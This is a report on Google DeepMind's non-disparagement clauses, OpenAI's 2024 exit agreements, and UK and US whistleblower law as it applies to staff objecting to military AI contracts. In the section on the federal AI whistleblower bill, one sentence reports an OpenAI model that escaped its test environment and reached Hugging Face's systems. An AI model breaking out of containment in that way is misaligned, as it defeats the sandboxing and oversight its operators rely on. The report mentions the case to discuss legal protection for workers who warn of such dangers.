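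Liguori had kept giving interviews. A few days before the Post's story, while she still had reason to worry about a lawsuit, she told Ette Media that speaking out was worth the risk. She urged others to do the same, arguing that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". Her own experience offers some support for this, since no report has emerged that Google took legal action against her. But hers is only one case, and she had already left the company and had the attention of several news organisations, so a colleague who still worked there would face different risks.

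### What Google conceded

Google's contracts for new recruits no longer extend the ban on criticism beyond the end of employment. A spokesperson confirmed to the Post that the company had recently removed that section, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google did not amend earlier contracts, but an unnamed executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left.

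The spokesperson also said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. But the staff in the Post's story wanted to warn the public, which internal channels do not allow them to do.

Accounts of the executive's statement differ in a way that could matter in a dispute. International Business Times and Radar Digital report that Google *does not* enforce the clause against former employees, while Breese, who interviewed Liguori after the announcement, reports that it *will not*. Only "will not" is a promise, since a company that has never sued a former employee could truthfully say it "does not" enforce the clause and still sue someone next year.

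The accounts also differ on which criticism the assurance protects. Breese writes that it protects workers who criticise Google after leaving, whereas Ette Media describes it as covering staff who have left, which would include criticism they made while employed. Liguori was still an employee when she commented to Bloomberg in the spring, so her comment is protected under Ette Media's version but may not be under Breese's. Google could settle both points by publishing what the executive said.

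Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a U-turn. The credit seems fair for the assurance, which came about two weeks after her resignation, while her former colleagues were protesting. The new contracts are harder to attribute because Google said only that it had changed them "recently", which could mean before the protest began.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Google had amended the old contracts or given its assurance in writing to the people it covers. Public attention had largely shifted to an upcoming vote on a union at the London office.

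### New recruits, current staff and former staff

A new recruit can criticise Google freely after she leaves, provided she reveals no secrets. Her longer-serving colleagues lack this right. The ban probably still applies while she works there, because Radar Digital's description implies that Google cut only the part of the clause that applied after employment.

Someone already working under an old contract gains the least. The ban still applies to him, and the executive's assurance does not cover criticism he makes while employed. Google could discipline or dismiss him for breaking his contract without suing him, and he would have to bring a case to show that it had acted unlawfully. Once he leaves, he has the assurance, but his contract is unchanged. If he plans to stay until 2035, he is relying on a 2026 statement by an executive who may leave before him, at a company that has already withdrawn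 one published promise about its AI work.

If both people left and then wrote a critical article together, only he would be in breach of his contract, even if they had once done the same job.

Former employees such as Liguori, who had feared being sued, gain the most in practice. A lawsuit can hurt even a defendant who wins, because she has to find lawyers and deal with the case for months or years. A believable promise not to sue removes that burden as well as the risk of losing.

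The promise has gaps. The executive made it to current UK staff, so people who had left years earlier would have had to learn of it from friends or the news. Their contracts still contain the clause, and a cautious publisher or new employer might ask about it. Some people also sign a settlement when they leave a company, often with its own non-disparagement clause. None of the reports says whether Google's promise covers such settlements.

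### Is the clause there to intimidate?

One of the employees who spoke to the Post argued, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The argument is attractive because it seems to follow from Google's own concession. If the company will never use the clause against former staff, it is unclear why it would keep it.

However, the clause's legal weakness does not by itself establish Google's motive, because a clause can be unenforceable against some statements and enforceable against others. UK law overrides such a clause when it would block a protected disclosure (a report of certain kinds of wrongdoing), but much ordinary criticism does not qualify. Google might therefore want the clause for cases in which a court would uphold it, such as when a senior manager leaves for a competitor and tells customers that Google's products are poor.

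It is also possible that Google included the clause without much thought. Companies reuse contract templates, and lawyers tend to leave in terms that have caused no trouble. Google has made a similar defence of the non-compete clauses that can keep DeepMind's UK researchers from joining rivals for up to a year after they leave. It said in 2025 that its contracts were in line with "market standards", according to TechSpot. There is no public record of Google defending the ban on criticism this way, though it would be natural to do so.

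Standard drafting could explain how the clause got into the contracts, but it doesn't explain well why the clause is still in the old ones, since by November Google had examined it closely enough to change the version for new recruits. Google could release existing staff without renegotiating hundreds of contracts by sending each person a short letter giving up its right to enforce the clause after they leave.

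A company has a legitimate interest in its reputation, which justifies some limits on current employees. Few employers would accept an engineer on their payroll telling customers to buy from a competitor. The case for a lifetime ban on criticism is much weaker. Defamation law already gives Google a remedy against many damaging falsehoods, and the duty of confidentiality protects its secrets. For former employees, the non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on opinions and on true statements that reveal nothing confidential. The public has the most reason to hear that kind of criticism, and Google has now accepted that it can do without the ban for new recruits.

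Google's better reply is that its assurance may bind it. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a party that clearly promises not to insist on a contractual right can be held to that promise if the other side has relied on it and going back on it would be unfair. In the classic case, *High Trees* (1947), a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. The judge held that the landlord could charge the full rent again once the flats had filled up, but he also said that it could not have claimed the missing rent for the war years.

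This would probably protect a former Google employee who gave an interview because the company had said it would not sue. It might not protect a later interview if Google had by then withdrawn the assurance and given fair notice. She would also have to prove what the executive promised, and the outcome could depend on whether the words were "does not" or "will not". If Google amended the contract, she would not have to argue about what was said.

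If the assurance in the reply binds Google, the old clause gives the company almost no power over people who have left, and it would lose little by deleting that part. If it doesn't, staff are right to want more. Google may have some other reason for leaving the contracts unchanged, such as reluctance to reopen terms during a union campaign, but it has not given one.

None of this proves that Google wrote the clause to frighten people. Motive matters less than the staff's argument suggests, though, because a clause can deter people whether or not it was meant to. An engineer deciding whether to talk to a journalist doesn't know how a court would rule, and can avoid the expense of finding out by staying silent.

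It is very hard to measure how many people the clause has deterred. Jornal 24 Horas cites the Post's observation that few people at Google had joined the recent calls to slow AI development, which came mostly from executives and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The clause may be part of the reason, but Google's researchers may also disagree with those calls or fear for their jobs. Many had forgotten what they signed, which is another reason not to attribute too much to the clause.

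### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

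OpenAI's terms were harsher than what is known of Google's. OpenAI could threaten to take something valuable from a former employee without first winning a lawsuit, and the secrecy made it hard for people to compare their terms. DeepMind's staff could discuss their clause with dozens of colleagues, and no report links the clause to their shares.

OpenAI's version may have been easier to challenge in one respect, though. A contributor to the online discussion *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, who had not seen the contracts, thought the agreement was almost certainly unenforceable because of how OpenAI had introduced it. The original employment contract told staff only that they would have to sign a "general release" when they left, which normally means giving up legal claims against an employer. OpenAI then added a lifetime ban on criticism to the release. On this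 view, the company had imposed a new term without warning and offered nothing new in return.

That argument applies less well to Google. Its staff received the clause when they were hired and got a job in exchange, so they would find it harder to claim surprise. A challenge would have to be based on what the clause forbids.

Like Google, OpenAI responded at first with an assurance about enforcement. The day after Piper's story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and invited worried former employees to contact him. For the moment, the signed agreements remained unchanged.

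Within about a week OpenAI went further and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also wrote to former employees to release them from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. DeepMind's staff were asking for much the same thing in November 2026, and OpenAI's letters show that a large AI company can do it quickly and without negotiating with each person.

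The release did not end the fear of speaking openly. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, four current and two former OpenAI employees, withheld their names. The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. One signatory worked at Google DeepMind and another had worked there, so the laboratory's management had reason to consider the issue more than two years before its own dispute.

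## What whistleblowing and employment law protects

The AI company staff who signed the 2024 letter complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still makes this complaint about American law. UK law is broader because it also covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. But most criticism of the Pentagon contract is policy dissent, meaning objection to a lawful decision, and usually reports neither wrongdoing nor a specific danger. A DeepMind engineer in London who tells a newspaper that the contract is wrong therefore gets little help from whistleblowing law and would have to rely on the law on discrimination, union activity or ordinary unfair dismissal.

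### What counts as a protected disclosure

The UK rules date from 1998. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, traces them to scandals and disasters of the 1980s and 1990s in which staff had often known about serious irregularities but feared the consequences of speaking. Parliament added the rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. To make a protected disclosure under the Act, a worker must give an approved recipient information that tends to show at least one of the following:

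- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Since April 2026 the list has also included sexual harassment. The wrong can be past, present or likely, and the wrongdoer need not be the employer. It can occur in any country and fall under any country's law. A London engineer could therefore qualify for protection by reporting that the US military was using Gemini to break American surveillance law.

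The worker has to convey facts. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that reporting that a hospital's wards have not been cleaned for two weeks gives information, while saying only that the hospital is breaking safety rules makes an allegation. The Court of Appeal later said in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement can be both, and that the test is whether it contains enough specific facts to tend to show one of the listed wrongs.

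A worker does not have to be right, but she must reasonably believe that her information tends to show wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a belief can be reasonable even if the worker has misunderstood the law. MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?* explains that workers in England, Wales and Scotland need not act in good faith, although a tribunal can cut an award by up to 25% if they acted in bad faith, for example out of a grudge. The law does not protect a threat to make a disclosure.

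Whistleblowing law usually doesn't protect staff who object to a lawful contract, because they aren't reporting any of the wrongs it lists. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016) that conduct can be immoral or undesirable without breaching a legal obligation, and that a worker needs more than a belief that something is wrong. Even before Google removed its pledge against weapons in 2025, breaching the AI Principles would not automatically have broken the law.

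Staff who object have their best argument under the health and safety category, because a danger does not have to be unlawful and "any individual" could include a civilian abroad. But a literal reading would cover every worker at an arms company, since weapons are meant to endanger people. A tribunal would probably look for something more specific, such as evidence that a model confuses civilians with soldiers. No judgment seems to settle how the category applies to military customers.

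### Going to a newspaper

The law protects a worker who reports a listed wrong to her employer or discloses it while taking legal advice, with no further conditions. It also protects her if she reports it to a regulator on an official list, provided she reasonably believes that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that her information is substantially true. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for workplace safety. The UK has no general regulator for AI, so a concern about a model's behaviour may not fall within any regulator's remit.

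The conditions for a newspaper are much stricter. Under section 43G, the worker must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the newspaper must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She also needs one of these grounds:

- She has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a listed regulator.
- She reasonably believes her employer will punish her if she tells it or the regulator.
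- No listed regulator covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer.

The ground about punishment gives DeepMind staff's fear some legal weight. But an employee relying on it would need to believe that Google *will* punish her, not just that it might. The dismissal of the DeepMind engineer in 2025 would support that belief. Alex Turner's open campaign would weaken it, because it led to no known discipline.

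A tribunal deciding whether it was reasonable to go to the press considers how serious the wrong is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier report. It also considers whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidentiality the employer owes to someone else. Google presumably owes the Pentagon such a duty, which would count against a worker who revealed details of the contract.

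Section 43H also protects disclosures about a wrong of an "exceptionally serious nature". The worker doesn't need any of the three grounds, but she must still believe that her information is substantially true, act reasonably and not be acting for personal gain. An engineer with good evidence that a model was about to be used to help select civilian targets illegally might meet this standard.

Under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure is not protected if the worker commits an offence by making it. A leak of classified information that breached the Official Secrets Acts would therefore lose protection, however serious the wrongdoing it revealed. It is less clear whether breaching American secrecy law would have the same effect, because the Act expressly allows for foreign law when it defines wrongdoing but does not mention it in the exception for offences.

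### Three statements tested

Suppose a DeepMind engineer in London, still employed there, gives a newspaper one of three statements.

The statement "Google's military work is immoral" would not qualify for whistleblowing protection, even if the engineer is sincere and reasonably thinks the public should hear it. It contains a moral judgement and no facts, and immorality is not one of the listed wrongs, so the conditions for going to a newspaper are irrelevant. Whistleblowing law would not stop Google from enforcing the ban on criticism in her contract. The main uncertainty is whether discrimination law would protect her for expressing a belief.

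*"The contract gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI."* This is specific and factual, and she could easily argue that disclosing it is in the public interest. Earlier press reports of the term would not disqualify her, because section 43L of the Act covers telling someone information they already know. A company breaks no law by giving up a veto, though. She could argue that the lack of a veto endangers people, but in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read the Act's word "likely" as more probable than not. She would need grounds for believing that someone would probably be in danger, beyond the fact that Google couldn't intervene.

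The answer could change if her team had found that Gemini often mistook ambulances for military trucks, and she knew that the Pentagon planned to use it on drone footage. The same remark about the veto would then help to explain a concrete danger. She would still have to meet the conditions for going to a newspaper, most easily by reporting the test results to Google first, since a complaint about the veto alone might not count as substantially the same information.

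If the engineer says "Google skipped a safety check that the law required" and names the check and the model, she has given information that tends to show a breach of a legal obligation. The public interest would be easy to establish. The main question is whether the law required the check. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google committed to a test in its framework and then skipped it, she could reasonably believe that Google had broken California law, which is enough under the UK Act. If the test appeared only in an internal plan, there may have been no legal breach, but she would still be protected if her mistake was reasonable.

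She would meet the basic conditions as soon as she told her manager. If she went straight to the newspaper, she would need to show that she reasonably expected punishment or concealment, or that the failure was exceptionally serious. If she had reported it internally in June and Google had done nothing by September, her case would be much stronger. Even then, a tribunal might find that she acted unreasonably if she handed over more confidential material than the story needed, or went to the newspaper when Google was about to run the missing test.

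### Remedies for punishment

Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* gives workers the right not to suffer a detriment for making a protected disclosure. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, lists the refusal of a pay rise or promotion as a possible detriment, so the law covers the stalled careers that staff feared as well as dismissal. Google would also be liable if colleagues, in the course of their work, harassed a worker over the disclosure, even if Google did not know, unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the harassment.

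The Court of Appeal held in *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) that a worker can claim for harm short of dismissal if her disclosure materially influenced how the employer treated her, even if there were other reasons. The test for dismissal is harder to meet, because the disclosure must be the only or principal reason. If it is, the dismissal is automatically unfair, even on her first day at work, and compensation has no upper limit. She can also apply within seven days of dismissal for interim relief, which can keep her pay coming until the hearing if she is likely to win.

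In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), the Supreme Court considered the dismissal of Kamaljeet Jhuti, who had reported suspected breaches of company and regulatory rules. Her manager then built a false case that she was performing badly, and a second manager believed it and dismissed her. The court held that the real reason for her dismissal was the one the first manager had hidden, which was that she had reported the suspected breaches. This ruling would help an engineer whose manager used a poor performance rating to get rid of her, but she would need evidence of what the manager had done.

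The law protects the disclosure but not everything a worker does to make or support it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, and the Court of Appeal accepted that the school had disciplined him for the break-in. An engineer who copied files without permission to support a warning would similarly risk being disciplined for the copying.

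Former workers can use these rules too. The Court of Appeal held in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) that an employer could be liable for a detriment it inflicted after the employment ended, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a worker could make a protected disclosure after leaving. But the rules do little about the fear of not finding work elsewhere, because outside a few sectors such as the health service, a whistleblower generally cannot use them against a different company that refuses to hire her.

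A critic whose statement fails the whistleblowing tests can still claim ordinary unfair dismissal if she has worked for Google for at least two years, a minimum that falls to six months in January 2027. Google would then have to show that it had a fair reason to dismiss her and followed a reasonable process. This right may save the job of someone who criticised the company mildly, but she can't rely on it because breaking a contract term might count as a fair reason.

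### How the law limits the ban on criticism

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any agreement between a worker and her employer, whether a contract or a settlement, void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. Google could not enforce the lifetime ban on criticism or a confidentiality clause against an engineer who made a protected disclosure about a skipped safety check, even if the contract did not mention this exception.

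Because of the words "in so far as", the rest of the clause still applies. Section 43J would not help the engineer who called Google's work immoral, and probably not the one who mentioned only the missing veto. Someone deciding whether to speak has to predict whether a tribunal would find her belief reasonable and her decision to go to a newspaper justified. If she is wrong, she has broken her contract, and Google's promise not to enforce the ban covers only former employees.

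A reform due in 2027 will void some gagging terms even if what the worker says is not a protected disclosure. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the new section 202A will apply to agreements that stop workers from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded to it. The government consulted until July 2026 on which agreements to exempt. The section won't apply to existing agreements, including the contracts that DeepMind's staff have already signed. It also doesn't cover criticism of military work as such, but someone who signs a contract after it takes effect might be able to say publicly that Google had discriminated against her for her beliefs about war.

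### Belief and union activity

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people for a religious or philosophical belief. It covers job applicants, and employees from their first day, and compensation has no upper limit. The main test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in the moral importance of climate change could qualify. The worker must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be a belief rather than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty aspect of human life and be reasonably serious and coherent. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

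The difference between a belief and an opinion is important for DeepMind staff. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on the effects. The tribunals treated this as an opinion that better evidence might change. An engineer who thinks today's models are too unreliable for military use is in much the same position. One who believes a machine should never decide to kill a person has a better claim, because greater accuracy would not answer her objection. The engineer dismissed in 2025 relies on a conviction that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, which may also qualify as a belief.

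Even if a belief qualifies, an employer may be able to restrict how a worker expresses it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), a school had dismissed an employee over Facebook posts about teaching on relationships and gender. The Court of Appeal held that an employer cannot dismiss someone merely because it or others dislike a protected belief. It may act against an objectionable way of expressing the belief, but its response must be proportionate, and the court found that this dismissal was not. *Arrowsmith v United Kingdom* (1978) is less helpful to campaigners. The European Commission of Human Rights accepted pacifism as a protected belief but held that leaflets urging soldiers not to serve in Northern Ireland did not express it. Google could similarly argue that a flyer about a particular contract is political campaigning and doesn't express a belief about war.

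Union law protects criticism of an employer when it is part of union activity. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer may not punish a worker for taking part in the activities of an independent union at an appropriate time, which means outside working hours or with the employer's consent. This applies even if the employer does not recognise the union. In *Bass Taverns v Burgess* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a pub manager who was also a union representative was still engaged in union activity when he disparaged his employer while recruiting trainees to the union.

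A DeepMind engineer who criticised the Pentagon contract at a union meeting might therefore have more protection than one who said the same thing alone on X. A newspaper interview is less certain to count as union activity, especially if the union had not authorised it. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported that Google agreed in November 2026 to let the union Prospect speak to its UK staff. The agreement should make it easier to organise such meetings openly, but it does not make an individual's campaign a union activity.

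### Staff in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives American employees a right that their British colleagues lack. It protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, which covers workers who act together over their working conditions even if they have no union. The Act excludes supervisors and managers, so it would probably not cover most of the US-based directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter.

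The right is much weaker when workers protest about a customer. In *Eastex v NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workers can seek to improve their conditions through political channels outside the workplace, but added that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. A petition asking Google to let engineers decline military assignments concerns their own work, so it is easier to defend as labour activity than one asking Google to drop the Pentagon because of what its weapons do to other people. Kathryn Spiers, whom Google fired in 2019, was in a stronger position than many critics of military contracts because her browser notification concerned workers' right to organise.

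Public attacks on a company's products can also lose protection. In *NLRB v Local 1229* (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a television station had circulated handbills that called its programmes poor but did not mention the dispute. The station fired them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty. A leaflet that attacks Gemini without connecting the criticism to working conditions would carry a similar risk.

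California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in conduct that would break the law. It does not cover objections to a lawful contract, and it generally does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Separate sections of the code bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities. These may help some campaigners, though Google could argue that it was regulating conduct at work.

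SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn California's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for such a risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, which excludes many serious accidents. The statute also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53, although Sayidali and colleagues describe the threshold as a condition for all safety disclosures. An employee who found that Google had ignored its published safety framework could therefore report it without alleging a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who reported a concern informed about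 its progress.

SB 53 would do little to protect critics of the Pentagon contract. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the main limit on the military's use of Google's AI is that the use must be lawful. An engineer who works on model efficiency is probably also outside the protected group, since assessing safety incidents is not her job.

An older federal statute, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, may be more useful. It protects employees of defence contractors who report a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to members of Congress, inspectors general, Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, or managers responsible for investigating misconduct, among others, but not to the press. The section may not cover every kind of agreement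 the Pentagon uses to buy AI. For staff who work under a covered contract, though, it already protects some warnings about dangers that are not illegal.

The Senate voted in May 2026 to strengthen section 4701. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces the bill, which aims to protect contractors' employees when a federal official orders retaliation against them. The change could matter if a Pentagon official pressed Google to remove a critic. Congress Docket's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) summarises an earlier version that also covered some refusals to obey an order.

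### The federal AI whistleblower bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. According to his press release, carried by Capitol Releases, it would cover current and former AI employees and offer reinstatement, back pay and damages. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand.

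The bill would not fully protect staff who speak to the press. In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. UK law already covers some of these situations. Even with the amendment, an engineer who simply thought the Pentagon contract was immoral would have no specific danger to report.

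The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A separate House draft published the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also contained whistleblower protections.

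Representatives introduced the House bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in September. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and that its sponsor listed SB 53 among the state laws it would override. If Congress passed it in that form, AI employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

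Bipartisan Senate talks on a wider AI safety bill had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). No federal whistleblower law specific to AI was known to be in force in early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

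## How objections fared inside the company

When staff complained in November 2026 that their contracts stopped them from warning the public, Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and pointed to its internal channels. An internal channel is any way to raise a concern inside the company, such as a confidential hotline, a petition or a message to an executive. It can offer an employee safety, a hearing or influence, but not necessarily all three.

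An employee is safe if nobody punishes her for speaking. She gets a hearing if someone with authority over the matter considers her argument and answers it. She has influence if what she said changes the decision, even slightly. An employee who writes to a hotline that nobody reads may be safe, but she gets no hearing. If an executive listens to an engineer, explains why he disagrees and then signs the contract, she has had a hearing but no influence.

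Between August 2025 and April 2026, DeepMind staff made at least five internal attempts to change Google's military and security work. Google is not known to have dismissed or demoted anyone for doing so. Some objectors got a partial hearing, but none is known to have changed the Pentagon contract.

### Channels for reporting misconduct

Under Google's Code of Conduct, employees with a concern can go to their manager, a human resources representative or the Ethics & Business Integrity department. They can report a suspected breach of the Code or any other company policy through the Alphabet Helpline, and a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. If they suspect misconduct by the chief executive, a senior vice president or anyone who reports directly to the chief executive, they can write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board.

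The Helpline accepts anonymous reports from employees, contractors, temporary staff and interns. Investigators can't contact anonymous reporters, who have to check back in case there are questions. Alphabet prohibits retaliation, which it defines to include demotion, dismissal and exclusion from opportunities such as client meetings. As written, this definition covers some of the less visible career damage that DeepMind staff feared.

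However, the ban on retaliation protects only people who report a possible violation of the Code, company policy or the law, or who take part in an investigation of one. Elsewhere in the Code, Google urges employees not to be silent if they think the company "may be falling short of our commitment". But the ban does not clearly cover an engineer who speaks up because she thinks the Pentagon contract falls short of Google's values, unless she also alleges that somebody broke a rule.

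These channels suit complaints that an investigator can check against a rule. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises one such complaint, by Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google UK. She reported a manager who had shown clients a nude photograph of his wife, and Google later sacked him for gross misconduct. Woodall then lost her own job in what Google called a normal restructuring. She claimed retaliation, but an employment tribunal dismissed all three of her claims. William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, alleges in an American lawsuit that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct.

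An investigator would find a complaint about the Pentagon contract much harder to handle. Google's AI Principles now require a project's likely benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, so an employee could argue that the contract fails this test and breaches company policy. But to uphold the complaint, the investigator would have to overrule senior executives on a matter of judgement.

Google has not published a comparable procedure for policy dissent. Employees who disagree with a contract can post in discussion forums, organise petitions or write to executives, but nobody is obliged to answer them.

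### DeepMind's route for safety concerns

DeepMind has a broader policy for concerns about AI safety, though outsiders know it mainly from the company's own survey answers. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that organised the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, asked AI companies about their whistleblowing rules in 2025. According to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), DeepMind answered that its policy covers pressure to compromise safety standards, discrepancies between the company's public claims and its internal practices, and credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a specific rule.

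An engineer who thinks today's models are too unreliable for military use might be able to report this as a credible safety concern. Another might argue that Demis Hassabis created a discrepancy the policy covers when he said, after Google had deleted its pledge on weapons, that its principles had not changed. Neither Alex Turner nor Sofia Liguori describes making a report under this policy, so its value for objections to military work is untested.

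DeepMind also told the Institute that its policy forbids blacklisting whistleblowers within the industry or taking legal action against them. It said it protects staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or accredited journalists, when internal channels fail to resolve a serious concern. In the same survey, it acknowledged that its agreements contained clauses limiting public disclosure. Perhaps the policy overrides those clauses when the concern is serious enough. If so, the employees who complained about the ban on criticism in November either did not know about the exception, did not trust it, or wanted to say things it did not cover. AIWI, the organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has said that many AI employees don't know their companies' policies, but it gave no figures.

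In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, close to Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4). Google scored 9 for its provisions on AI safety but 2 for how easily people can find the policy, since DeepMind has not published one. The Institute worked from published rules and survey answers, so these scores measure what the company promises.

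The promises on timing are also in doubt. In 2025 DeepMind said it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave an update within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. A year later the Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within a week and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months. It is unclear whether DeepMind changed its policy or only described it differently.

Even an excellent reporting system would give staff little influence if the people who received the reports could not act on them. The Institute found it unclear which body inside Google, if any, could stop the release of a dangerous model without senior executives' agreement. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that only a select group of employees can use the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires.

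### Five attempts from inside

People who opposed Google's military work mostly raised their objections directly with colleagues and executives. The scores below are based on public evidence, much of it from the objectors themselves.

| Attempt | Safety | Hearing | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liguori's letter and posts about Project Nimbus, from August 2025 | Partial: she kept her job, but Google deleted some posts | Poor: a manager refused a team discussion | None known |
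| Turner's email to three chief executives, February 2026 | Good | None: nobody replied | None known |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | Good, as far as is known | Good: Dean met the organiser | Perhaps some on Dean, none known on the contract |
| Turner's proposal for contract terms, March and April 2026 | Good | Partial: junior staff looked at it | None known |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Good, as far as is known | Poor: the answer came after Google had signed | None known |

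### Liguori's team

Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025 to a team called Impact Accelerator, which looked for socially useful applications of AI. She was working on routing electricity through the power grid more efficiently. She had spent much of her leave watching the war in Gaza, and shortly after her return she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Breese quotes her as asking, "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?" The news organisation openDemocracy has seen the letter, which supports this part of her account.

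She then asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. So she began posting links to news articles about the contract in internal channels. By her account, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

The manager may have had a reasonable motive, since a meeting about power grids is an odd place to debate a war and some of Liguori's colleagues may have had family in Israel or Gaza. But the manager could have suggested a better place, and there is no indication that this happened. There was also a factual question to discuss. Google has said that its work under Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", but training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israel's defence ministry could use the full range of Google's cloud AI tools. Google could have sent someone who knew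 the contract to answer the team's questions.

The deletions are harder to defend as a matter of tone. A rule against aggressive language makes sense when employees insult each other, but Liguori was linking to published journalism, and the word that led to the deletions, "genocide," was the substance of her accusation. Colleagues could hardly discuss whether Google was contributing to a genocide without using the word.

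Turner's experience makes enforcement of the rule look uneven. His February message to colleagues described most of the people killed in the American attacks off Venezuela as "likely innocent fishermen", and he does not report that anyone removed it. Different moderators may have handled the two cases, and Turner avoided the most contentious legal term. Still, an employee comparing them might conclude that Google tolerated accusations against the Pentagon more readily than those against Israel.

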